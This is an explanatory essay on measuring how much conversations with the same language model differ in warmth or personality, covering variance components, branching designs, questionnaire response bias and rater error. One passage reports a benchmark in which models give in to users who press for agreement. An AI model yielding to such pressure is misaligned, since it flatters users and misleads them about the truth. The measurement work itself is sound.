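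The ICC also depends on how varied the groups are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare differences between test questions with an agent's inconsistency on the same question. A mixture of very easy and very hard questions would raise this ICC even if the agent were no more consistent. Similarly, a researcher who adds conversations about grief to a set about programming will probably raise the ICC for warmth without changing the model.

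### The branching design

The analyses so far can show that conversations differ, but not when they began to differ. To find that out, the researcher can save conversations at various points and continue them many times from each saved point.

A model can be asked for several replies from the same point in a conversation because it normally keeps no memory between requests. The chat application stores the dialogue and sends it again with each message. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) explains this and presents a game of Twenty Questions for teaching people about AI, in which players can repeat a question without changing the history. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether the object was relatively small, then gave a different answer when asked again from the same point. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) calls a saved conversation a *checkpoint* and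 a continuation from it a *branch*.

To study warmth, the researcher would take these steps:

1. Start 20 conversations with the same model and prompt, send each the same scripted messages, and save each one after reply t.
2. From each saved conversation, draw ten separate continuations up to reply 20, using the rest of the script.
3. Score reply 20 in all 200 continuations and calculate the components as before, with each saved conversation as a group.
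4. Repeat this for other values of t.

If H is the conversation up to the point where she saved it, the law of total variance gives

Var(reply 20) = Var(E[reply 20 | H]) + E[Var(reply 20 | H)]

The first term is the variance between saved conversations, and the second is the variance among continuations of the same one. The first divided by the total is the share of the variance in reply 20 explained by the conversation up to reply t. This share is zero before the first reply if the starting prompts are identical, and it never falls as t increases, because a longer history contains the shorter one. Its rise shows when random differences become lasting.

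Three causes of warmth from earlier in the discussion would look quite different, as would a chain in which each reply depends on the one before. In this table, half of all replies are warm overall:

| What determines a reply's tone | Settled before reply 1 | After reply 1 | After reply 10 | After reply 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% chance of matching the first reply | 0% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
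| 90% chance of matching the previous reply | 0% | under 1% | 1% | 64% |
| Warm prompt in half the conversations, curt in half (each followed 90% of the time) | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The 64% comes from expected scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which have a variance of 0.16 out of a total of 0.25. A researcher who saved the conversations only after reply 19 could not tell the last three rows apart. If she saves them at several points, she can distinguish between a character that was there from the start, one that began by chance and persisted, and a mood that lasts for a few replies.

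The design also prevents carryover among continuations from the same point from inflating the result, because they can't influence one another. If she draws several replies to the same message at the same point, she can separate an instance's particular reaction to that message from sampling noise.

### What branching has shown so far

Researchers have already used branching to study answers and decisions. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues took single answers from GPT-3.5, now an old model, and drew many continuations from each token. In one quiz answer, the most likely outcome was the correct name, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. After that, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong name, Mia Sara. Sometimes the decisive token was only a punctuation mark or a space.

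Other outcomes develop gradually. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning that a model had written after being given a hint towards a wrong answer. They removed the hint, gave the model the first few sentences of the reasoning, and drew 100 continuations. They then repeated this with more and more of the sentences. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually as sentences were added. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents typically settled on an action about halfway through their reasoning, after changing their preference six times on average.

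A change to one reply can alter the wording of later replies without changing the model's later behaviour. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes a simulated committee in which a small change to a model's internal state altered one reply. In 15 such cases, the later text was always different, but a later preference or decision changed in only four and the final decision in three. The researchers had selected these cases, so the proportions don't show how often this happens in general. A study of warmth should therefore score the tone of later replies and not just check whether the words differ.

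Some details of the design matter more than they might seem to:

- **Temperature.** At temperature zero, continuations from the same point are nearly identical, so almost any difference between conversations will appear to be settled. The committee study used deterministic generation, and all 16 of its unaltered replays reproduced the original exactly. The researcher should use the temperature that users get.
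- **The source of the early replies.** Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere usually changed a model's decisions much less than sentences it had produced itself at that point. A planted warm greeting may therefore have less effect than one that arises by chance.
- **The user's messages.** A fixed script leaves out the user's reactions. As Li and colleagues say of their own replays, the results apply only to the messages in the script.
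- **The number of conversations.** Ten continuations from each of 20 conversations give 200 scores but only 20 independent histories. More continuations make each history's average more accurate, but they can't make up for having sampled too few histories.

### How far to trust the estimates

With only 20 conversations, the estimates are very uncertain. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.41 for the ICC, and from about 0.05 to 0.78 for the reliability of a five-reply average. The chat that looked two points warmer was estimated to be one point warmer, but reliabilities within that interval would give estimates anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6 points.

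Variance components for models are often estimated less precisely, because studies rarely include many models. In Kishore's example with three models, the upper end of the interval for differences in their average scores was more than 50 times the estimate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of its tests for ranking five real models at 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the tests could be useless for ranking those models or good at it.

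Estimates can be negative, although a true variance cannot. If the mean square between conversations had been 1.2 and the one within them 1.5, the estimated conversation component would have been −0.06. When conversations don't differ at all, this happens slightly more than half the time in a study of this size, so it isn't a sign of a mistake. Many programs report zero instead, which is reasonable for a single study. But averaging such results over many studies would give a positive component even if the true value were zero, so a researcher who combines studies should keep the negative estimates. A clearly negative estimate might mean that the model avoids repeating itself, for example by following a joke with a plain reply.

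The method also treats the step from 1 to 2 on a warmth scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be true of human or machine ratings. If most replies already get the top score, a warmer conversation can't stand out, and the variance shrinks. Kishore recommends checking the results with a model designed for ordered categories. A yes-or-no score causes a related problem because its variance depends on its average, so two sets of conversations could have different variance components just because one has more warm replies.

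A score can be reliable without measuring what its name suggests. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and found that the models' ratings agreed more with one another than with those of expert human raters. If a scoring model gives replies higher warmth scores just for being longer, the conversation component will reliably measure which conversations have longer replies.

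Percentages need particular care, because a component's share of the variance can change when the component itself doesn't. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analysed 12,933 answers about brands, which an automatic classifier had scored for how positive they were. The language of the question accounted for 26% of the variance. Without the English answers, language's share fell to 5%, while the brand's share rose from 1.5% to 2.2%. The brand's share rose even though the variance between brands fell by almost half, because the total variance fell by a larger proportion.

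The 26% doesn't show why English was different either. The models may have been more negative in English, or the classifier may have handled English differently, since its documented sentiment training examples included English but none of the study's other languages. A conversation component has the same limitation. A value of 0.30 could come from different system prompts, from memories of past chats or from chance differences in early replies that persisted. A researcher can rule out the first two if she knows that all the prompts and settings were identical, but she can't rule them out with a user's ordinary chat history.

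## How much do conversations differ when model and prompt are the same?

Conversations with the same model and prompt differ, but probably by less than the most relevant study suggests. Most studies of repeated output compare single answers, which can't show whether a difference would last. *Stable Personas*, by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, measured each of its longer conversations three times, so it can estimate how much whole conversations differ. But its models were mostly playing assigned characters, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for warmth in ordinary chats.

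### Two experiments with assigned personas

The models played adults with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or received no persona. The researchers scored them from 0 to 36 on a 12-item index from a clinical questionnaire. For the *self-report*, the model filled in the questionnaire about itself. For the *observer rating*, three models that had not seen the persona instructions filled it in about the text, and the researchers averaged their scores. Five psychologists rated 20 of the texts the same way, and their average scores agreed closely with those of the three models (an intraclass correlation of 0.95).

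The single-turn experiment had 3,473 conversations, each consisting of a description of a typical workday followed by the questionnaire. It used seven models, three personas and three wordings of the persona prompt, with 50 runs of each combination, plus 50 runs per model with no persona. The 18-turn experiment had 1,370 conversations, about 20 for each combination. In these, another model asked neutral follow-up questions about the workday, and the researchers took both scores after turns 6, 12 and 18.

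The table shows the percentage of the total variance that the researchers assigned to each source:

| Source | Single-turn, self-report | Single-turn, observer | 18-turn, self-report | 18-turn, observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.30 | 89.50 | 90.83 | 80.33 |
| Model | 0.30 | 2.60 | 0.43 | 3.98 |
| Prompt wording | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.76 |
| Turn | – | – | 0.00 | 1.32 |
| Conversation | – | – | 5.47 | 5.72 |
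| Residual | 6.80 | 7.20 | 2.58 | 6.88 |

The persona accounts for most of the variance because the researchers made the personas extremely different. In the single-turn experiment, the average self-report was 1.2 for the low persona and 29.0 for the high one. The last two rows are the relevant ones for a user comparing two chats, because they contain the variance that persona, model, prompt and turn don't explain.

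In the 18-turn experiment, conversation and residual together account for 8.05% of the variance in self-reports. Conversation's share of that is 5.47 / 8.05, or about 0.68. For observer ratings, its share is 5.72 / 12.60, or about 0.45. These shares are intraclass correlations (ICCs) for conversations with the same model, persona and prompt. If one conversation's self-report is three points above its group's average at turn 6, then with an ICC of 0.68 we would expect it to be about two points above average at turn 12.

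Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues interpret the conversation component as stable differences between conversations. If they are right, instances with the same model and prompt have noticeably different characters, at least when they describe themselves.

### Most of the conversation component may come from interactions

The statistical model behind the table adds separate effects for the persona, the language model and the prompt. It therefore assumes that a given prompt wording shifts every persona's score by the same amount, but the published averages show that the shift differs between personas.

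The researchers intended the three wordings to be equivalent. One describes the symptoms in sentences, another paraphrases the first, and the third rates the symptoms on a scale from 1 to 7. With the moderate persona, the average self-report at turn 6 was lower for the rating format (12.5) than for the two descriptions (18.6 and 19.5). With the high persona, it was higher for the rating format (29.9) than for the descriptions (26.9 and 27.8). One reason may be that the wordings aren't quite equivalent, since only the rating format uses the word "mild" for the moderate persona's symptoms.

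These shifts partly cancel when averaged over personas, so prompt wording appears to explain only 0.69% of the variance. Models show a similar pattern. Of the seven models, DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest average self-report without a persona (10.0 at turn 6) and the highest when it played the high persona (31.6).

As in the earlier example of a missing term, a statistical model that leaves out these interactions counts them as differences between conversations.

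We can estimate the size of this error from the published averages for each persona with each model and each prompt. For every such average, subtract the value that the separate effects predict, square the difference, and take the mean of the squares, weighted by the number of conversations. The results, as percentages of the total variance in the 18-turn experiment, are roughly:

| | Self-report | Observer |
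|---|---|---|
| Published conversation component | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Persona-by-prompt interaction | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Persona-by-model interaction | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Left for differences between conversations | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Residual | 2.6 | 6.9 |

By this estimate, the two interactions account for at least three quarters of the published conversation component. Correcting for them lowers the ICC from 0.68 to about 0.35 for self-reports and from 0.45 to about 0.14 for observer ratings. The standard deviation of the conversation component falls from 2.6 to about 1.3 points for self-reports and from 1.8 to about 0.8 for observer ratings. A reader would probably not notice differences of this size on a 36-point scale.

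The true figures could be even lower, because the estimate leaves out interactions among all three factors. When Gemini 3 Pro played the moderate persona, its self-reports at turn 6 had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, much larger than any other model's. If Gemini reacted unusually strongly to one of the wordings, the estimate would also count that as a difference between conversations. A researcher with the full data could find out by refitting the statistical model with the missing terms.

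Other missing terms instead make conversations look less consistent than they are, because the variation they would explain goes into the residual. The statistical model allows only one change over time for all personas, but between turns 6 and 18 the average observer rating fell by 3.5 points for the high persona and rose slightly for the low one. This mismatch accounts for a little under 1% of the total variance in observer ratings, too little to change the results much.

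### What else two conversations may not share

Every conversation with a given persona and prompt began with the same message, but the partner's later questions depended on what the model had just said. If a model happened to mention a quarrel with a colleague in its first reply, the next question might be about the quarrel, and the whole conversation could then show more impulsive behaviour. The conversation component includes such effects. They are real differences between conversations, and a user's own questions would have similar effects, but they don't show that the model would behave differently if it received the same messages.

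The scoring method can also link one measurement to the next. A model that can see its earlier questionnaire answers may repeat them, and the observer ratings overlap because each covers all the text so far. The group's follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, removed both links. It gave the questionnaire in a separate branch of the conversation, kept the answers out of the model's context, and had the observers rate only the text since the last measurement.

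The follow-up also had a scripted version, in which every conversation covered the same three situations in random order, with fixed follow-up questions. In this version, the decline in observer ratings shrank by up to 97%. This suggests that the personas faded in free conversation partly because the talk moved to topics where their symptoms didn't show. Conversations can differ for the same reason. A model may seem to have lost its playfulness only because the last few messages gave it no occasion to joke.

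### Conversations with no persona

The 50 single-turn runs per model with no persona are the closest this study comes to ordinary chat. Within each model, these runs had the same prompt, so missing interactions can't affect them:

| Model | Self-report, average | Self-report, standard deviation | Observer, average | Observer, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.88 | 2.6 | 0.91 |
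| GPT OSS 120B | 17.5 | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.1 | 1.24 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 1.36 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 2.83 | 5.1 | 1.80 |
| Grok 4.1 | 12.4 | 3.53 | 2.1 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9 | 6.28 | 1.9 | 1.09 |

The spread of DeepSeek's self-reports is seven times that of Claude's. DeepSeek alone contributes about 60% of the average variance across the seven models, so a single figure for how much language models vary between runs would describe hardly any of them.

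DeepSeek's scores ranged from 0 to 17. Their standard deviation was 6.28, compared with about 5.2 for scores spread evenly over that range, so they tended towards the two ends. A user who gave DeepSeek this questionnaire in two chats could easily think she had met two different characters. DeepSeek may sometimes answer as an AI that has no such symptoms and sometimes as an ordinary person, because "a typical workday in your life" in the prompt could refer to either. This switching could be an artefact of the questionnaire.

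The observers' ratings of what DeepSeek wrote varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.09, about the same as for Claude, GPT-5.1 and Grok. The ratings were close to zero and had little room to vary, so this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. But the results still show that a model can describe itself very differently from one run to the next without any matching difference in the rest of its text. A user who asks two instances what they are like may therefore get contrasting answers even if the instances otherwise behave the same way.

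Each run was measured only once, so we can't tell from these figures whether a difference would last or vanish in the next reply. The 18-turn experiment had 20 conversations per model with no persona, and for some models the conversations became more different over time. The standard deviation of the observer ratings rose from 1.21 at turn 6 to 2.88 at turn 18 for Claude, and from 0.56 to 2.40 for Gemini, but it fell slightly for GPT-5.1 and Grok. The increases could come from carryover, the partner's different questions, or both.

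### How much other studies leave to repetition

Several other studies report how much a model's responses vary when researchers repeat the same request. Most of these studies compare single answers rather than whole conversations, and none was designed to measure a conversation's character.

In Haase and colleagues' study of creativity, 12 models each answered ten prompts 100 times. The prompts all asked for uses for a plastic bottle, and a program scored the ideas for originality. Differences between the same model's answers to the same prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality and 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas.

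In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) studied models that stand in for people in surveys. They built each persona from 31 recorded attributes of a real respondent to the European Social Survey, such as age, health and personal values. GPT-5-mini played 1,000 personas and answered 15 attitude questions three times as each one, with no access to its earlier answers. On average, differences between personas accounted for 82.5% of the variance in answers and differences between repetitions for 17.5%, a test–retest ICC of 0.825. Two answers to the same question from the same persona were identical 70.5% of the time.

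Models repeat themselves much less exactly in free text. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, asked eight models to introduce themselves three times as each of 1,144 personas, with 26 attributes per persona. They measured seven linguistic features of each introduction and calculated the share of variation that lay between personas (the intraclass correlation, or ICC). The average ICC ranged from 0.51 for Qwen3-4B, whose introductions followed a rigid template, to 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play. With MiniMax, two introductions by the same persona differed almost as much as introductions by different personas.

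*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a model gives in to a user who presses for agreement, and whether it acknowledges the user's feelings appropriately. Another model plays the user, writing five messages that adapt to the replies, and a third model judges the transcript. When the researchers repeated whole conversations with three of the tested models, the failure rate changed by 3 to 5 percentage points for giving in and by 4 to 11 for acknowledging feelings.

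The table puts these beside two studies discussed earlier, Kriegmair and Wulff's 74.9 million ratings of words and Żatuchin's scores for answers about brands:

| Study | What was repeated | Sources separated | Share left to repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, single-turn | A workday description and a questionnaire | Persona, model, prompt | 6.8% (self-report), 7.2% (observer) |
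| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 18-turn | A conversation, measured three times | Persona, model, prompt, turn, conversation | 5.5% conversation and 2.6% residual (self-report); 5.7% and 6.9% (observer) |
| Haase and colleagues | A list of ideas | Model, prompt, their interaction | 10.6% (originality), 33.7% (number of ideas) |
| Suchecki and Florès | A survey answer | Persona | 17.5% on average, 5.3 to 35.5% by question |
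| Xiao and colleagues | A self-introduction | Persona | 49 to 83%, by model |
| Kriegmair and Wulff | A rating of one word | Word, model, their interaction | At most about 51% |
| Żatuchin | An answer about a brand (for 3 of 15 prompts) | Language, brand, provider, prompt | At most 69% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A conversation with five replies | None | Not calculated |

The percentages in the last column can't be ranked against each other, so they don't show that models are about ten times as consistent when they play people with ADHD as when they introduce themselves.

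### Why the shares can't be ranked

Let R be the variance among repetitions and D the variance that comes from everything the researchers varied on purpose. The share left to repetition is

R / (R + D)

If R and D are both 1, the share is 50%. If the researchers choose more extreme prompts and D rises to 9, the share falls to 10%, even though the model is no more consistent than before.

The single-turn ADHD experiment shows how strong this effect can be. The variance of the moderate persona's self-reports was 15.9, of which about 6.3 came from the prompt wording and 3.3 from the model. The remaining 6.3 is about 40% of that persona's total. When the low and high personas are included, the remaining share is only 6.8%, even though the moderate conversations are the same in both calculations.

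Among runs with one model and no persona, repetition accounts for 100% of the variance by definition, because nothing else varies. This is true for both DeepSeek and Claude, even though one has seven times the spread of the other.

A component's share of the variance can rise while its variance falls, or fall while its variance rises. When Żatuchin left out the English answers, the brand's share and the residual share both moved in the opposite direction from their variances. The residual share rose from 69% to 91% although the residual variance fell by more than half, because the other components together shrank by a larger proportion.

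Suchecki and Florès found a similar reversal between two of their questions. They expressed each variance as a fraction of the variance among the matched human respondents, which gives every question a common yardstick:

| Question | Variance between repetitions | Total variance | Share left to repetition | Identical pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 0.045 | 0.128 | 35.5% | 92.1% |
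| Loyalty towards leaders | 0.263 | 1.204 | 21.9% | 73.6% |

The answers about politics are the least consistent of all 15 by the share of variance that lies between repetitions, but the most consistent by exact agreement. This is because GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for nearly nine in ten personas. The personas differed so little that even a few changed answers made up a large part of the total variance. Answers about loyalty towards leaders had almost six times as much variance between repetitions, but it was a smaller share of the total because the personas differed much more.

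The trait matters too, since the two figures from Haase and colleagues come from the same answers. Their prompts asked for original ideas but didn't specify how many, so the prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality and only 4% in the number of ideas. The variance between models in originality was also three times as large when the prompt began "You are the most creative person on the planet" as it was with a plain request.

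Averaging can also reduce the variance between repetitions. Answers in that study contained about 48 ideas on average, and each answer's originality score was the mean over its ideas. If the ideas varied independently, chance differences between them would mostly cancel out. In the word-rating study, each score was a single number from one short reply. In a study of warmth, repetition variance will likewise be lower if each long reply is scored as a whole than if each sentence is scored separately.

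### What the leftover variance contains

The word "repetition" means different things in different rows of the table. Haase and colleagues point out that their figure includes sampling noise, which comes from the random choice of tokens, and anything else that changed between runs, such as the load on the server or an unannounced update to the model. A user who sends the same prompt to the same model name experiences all of this variation together.

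In the word-rating study, differences between words that all the models agree on account for 32% of the variance, and the interaction between model and word accounts for the 17% already mentioned. The remaining 51% combines variation between repeated answers with some models' tendency to give higher or lower ratings overall, so repetition accounts for at most that much. The leftover variance in the brand study is even more mixed. Most of it can't be separated from interactions, because 12 of the 15 prompts were sent only once for each combination of brand, language and provider. Żatuchin warns against treating it as pure noise and, in a corrected version of the paper, dropped earlier estimates of how reliable repeated answers are.

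Raters also add noise. In the 18-turn experiment, agreement among the three rating models fell from an ICC of 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Some of the 6.9% residual in the observer ratings therefore comes from raters disagreeing about the text, a source of noise that self-reports don't have. This may be one reason conversations looked more consistent in self-reports than in observer ratings.

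A standard deviation in points avoids the changing total if the studies use the same scale. If they don't, differences among people can serve as a common reference. In the survey study, the variance between repeated answers from one persona was 0.098 of the human variance. The share of human variance that people's recorded attributes couldn't explain was 0.808, about eight times as large. Repeated runs of one GPT-5-mini persona are therefore much more alike than real people who share a profile. This doesn't carry over directly to chat, where replies are longer and each one can influence the next, but it makes sampling alone less likely to produce instances as different as two strangers.

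### Stable averages can hide changes in single conversations

Pulipaka and colleagues' failure rate for giving in is an average over 390 scenarios, so changes in opposite directions cancel. The small changes they found between runs therefore don't show that a model treats the same user in much the same way each time.

Suppose a quarter of the scenarios got a different verdict when the researchers ran them again, with each change equally likely to go either way. About 98 verdicts would change, but changes in one direction would typically outnumber changes in the other by only about 10, so the overall failure rate would move by about 2.5 percentage points. A researcher who saw only the averages would think the model was very consistent, even though a user in one of those 98 scenarios might see it stand firm one day and give in the next.

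In the same tests, a system prompt could have a much larger effect. An instruction to put accuracy first lowered the rate of giving in by 24 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model, and raised the rate of cold or dismissive replies for all eight models. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, failures to acknowledge feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. If only one of a user's two chats had such an instruction, they could differ in warmth far more than repeated chats with the same prompt normally do, and the difference would recur each time she started again under the same conditions.

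## Could a stable difference come from the test and not the model?

Yes, a questionnaire can give two conversations different scores, and repeat those scores every time, even if the conversations have the same character. People or models rating the replies can also create a false difference or hide a real one.

### Reliable scores can be wrong

A test can be *reliable*, meaning it gives about the same score each time, without being *valid*, meaning it measures what the researcher wants to measure.

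*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) shows that a simulation can give consistent answers and still be inaccurate. Six models played patients from published cases and filled in a clinical questionnaire about their symptoms, 50 times in each condition. In 30% of the combinations of question and condition, the model gave the same answer all 50 times, but the scores were higher than the published ones.

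A further problem is that personality questionnaires were written and validated for people. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) ask whether these questionnaires describe language models appropriately at all. It isn't clear what a model's answer to "I like to go to parties" could be about.

### How a habit of agreeing becomes a false trait

*Response bias* is a tendency to favour one end of a scale or one labelled option, regardless of the question. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence has an effect of around 10% in surveys.

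A questionnaire on neuroticism might include the statements "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, so subtracting the second answer from 6 turns it into an anxiety score. Two models that are neither anxious nor calm could still answer differently if one always answers 4 and the other always answers 2.

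| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Anxiety from first item | Anxiety from second item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model that answers high | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Model that answers low | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

If every item resembled the first, the model that answers high would seem two points more anxious than the other, and if every item resembled the second, two points calmer. Either result would recur whenever the researcher repeated the test. With equal numbers of both kinds of item, the false difference would disappear.

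Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this into a method. Let m be the middle of the scale, F the average answer to items where agreement indicates the trait, and R the average answer to items where disagreement does. Then

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

For the model that answers high, this gives a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of +1.

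### Response bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests. They presented each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

If respondents differ mainly in a trait, those with a high F should have a low R. Among people, the correlations between F and R for the five traits ran from −0.69 to −0.82, as expected. Among the models, they ran from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool".

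If trait and bias are independent and vary by the amounts σ²_trait and σ²_bias, and random error is small, the correlation ρ gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

σ²_bias / (σ²_trait + σ²_bias) = (1 + ρ) / 2

The result is 81 to 90% for the models and 9 to 16% for people. Five of the models answered all 300 items with the same number, but leaving them out only lowers the models' range to about 78 to 87%.

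The share of variance due to bias depends on the size of the other components. If developers train their models towards much the same helpful manner, the models will differ little in their traits, and even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining variance. The 81 to 90% share is therefore strong evidence against using such questionnaires to rank models, but weaker evidence that the models have no character.

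The researchers also looked at 29 questionnaires, subscales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. Items on the same scale seemed to measure the same thing when nearly all of them pointed the same way, but this agreement disappeared as the proportion of reversed items approached half (a correlation of −0.95 across the 29, compared with −0.41 for people). Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96 for the one-sided scales and −0.52 for one balanced task.

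Observing a model's behavior instead of asking about its personality doesn't solve the problem if the task has fixed options. A model that tends to choose option B will appear to prefer risk if B is always the risky lottery.

The models' biases ran in both directions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain them. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found extreme biases on yes-or-no questions, some towards yes and others towards no, in current models, including ones that reason before they answer.

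These studies compare models, while the user with two chats compares instances of one model. Her chats would normally have the same response bias, so it would cancel out when she compares them. The bias would cause a false difference if she asked them different questions, or if something in one chat changed how the model uses the scale.

### The order of the questions

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same model's scores change with the way researchers ask the questions. Their framework, PERSIST, covers 25 open-source models and more than two million responses. It uses a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits and a 27-item one on manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness.

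In the main experiment, the model answered the questions one at a time in 250 random orders, at temperature zero and with the earlier questions and answers in context. Each order counted as a separate instance of the model, and any differences between instances came from the order, apart from rounding effects.

Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answered 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3. For a trait score that averages nine questions, the standard deviation would be only about 0.1 if the answers varied independently, but larger if an order that raised one answer tended to raise the others.

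Tosato and colleagues then changed other conditions:

- **Size.** Larger models gave more consistent answers. Only one model in the experiments on order had more than 400 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 405B, so the figure for the largest models rests on a single case.
- **Paraphrase.** They used 100 rewordings of each question. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, rewording caused more variation than reordering. In the 19 smaller ones, the difference wasn't significant.
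- **Reasoning.** Answers usually varied more when models reasoned first. These runs used a temperature of 0.6, so each chain of thought added many random draws before the answer.
- **Conversation history.** Having earlier questions and answers in context made the small models less consistent and the four large ones more consistent.
- **Items written for language models.** Replacing "Is talkative" with "I generate lengthy, detailed responses", and other items in the same way, made no significant difference to the variation.

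The result for conversation history matters most for a user who tests a single chat. If a large model's earlier answers make its later ones more stable, its personality may seem very consistent in that chat partly because the model is repeating what it has already said.

Tosato and colleagues' data show that two instances of one model can get different scores because of the order of the questions alone. They also conclude that current models may lack the architecture for "genuine behavioral consistency". The data don't support a conclusion that broad, since larger models varied less and the test covers only one narrow kind of behaviour, choosing a number from 1 to 5.

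### Instructions, symbols and context

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 693 questions from 39 questionnaires to see what happens to models' answers when the answer options are reordered or a statement is negated. It remained unclear how much such changes affect the answers compared with the trait itself.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured how personas and prompt variations affected the answers of 13 small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They combined five personas with five versions each of the persona's wording, the instructions, the question and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). The versions were meant to be equivalent, so ideally only the persona would affect the answers.

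The researchers recorded the probability of each answer to every prompt. To compare two prompts, they calculated the average number of steps the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Two prompts with the same meaning typically differed by half a step to a full step. In most models, the instructions and symbols had larger effects than the wording of the persona or question. For many questions, the supposedly irrelevant changes together explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did. The researchers acknowledge that their personas may say too little about the traits, which would exaggerate this result.

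Earlier parts of a conversation can also change the scores. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 39,240 personality records from four models and two agent frameworks (software that lets a model plan and act in several steps). In neutral conditions, a model's scores hardly changed over five trials. The researchers then told the models they were in a certain place, such as a bar, or had just been through an event such as a divorce or job loss. After GPT-4o-mini was told it had been through a divorce, its neuroticism rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion fell by 10.3, on scales with a maximum of 60.

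The prompts told the models to consider the event, so GPT-4o-mini may simply have answered as a divorced person would. This makes the result less alarming, but it is still as relevant to a user. If she has discussed her divorce in one chat and a holiday in another, the model could answer a questionnaire very differently in the two chats and still respond to her next cover letter in the same way.

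### Which results reach current large models?

| Finding | Newest or largest models tested |
|---|---|
| Response bias outweighs traits (Meyer and colleagues) | Ten proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, in April and May 2026 |
| Order and paraphrase change answers (Tosato and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 235B |
| Reasoning increases variation (Tosato and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B |
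| Instructions and symbols can outweigh the persona (Schwager and colleagues) | Models with 14 billion parameters |
| Life events change scores (Yu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS 120B |

The evidence on response bias is the most up to date. The ten proprietary models had about half as much of it as the open ones, averaging 0.23 on the researchers' index compared with 0.48. People's averaged answers scored 0.09, but averaging cancels out individual biases. Compared with a typical individual, the proprietary models had about the same bias for agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly double for openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but response bias is probably a smaller problem in the models most people use than the 81 to 90% suggests.

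The findings of Schwager and colleagues may not apply to large models at all. The effect of question order probably does to some extent, since it was smaller in larger models but still present in the largest one tested.

### A careless rater and a biased one

Rating a model's replies avoids asking the model about itself, though raters also make errors. The ratings can differ from self-reports. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, for example, found that in long conversations self-reports stayed stable while observer ratings fell.

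Random errors make a real difference harder to see. Suppose one instance is warm in 80% of its replies and another in 40%, and a rater mislabels one reply in five, whatever its tone. The expected share labelled warm is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% for the first instance and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% for the second. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24, and the researcher needs about three times as many replies to detect it.

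A rater who reads the whole conversation can make the opposite error because of the *halo effect*, in which one impression influences later judgements. If the first reply is charming, the rater may read the next few as friendlier than they are. An abrupt first reply can make them seem less friendly.

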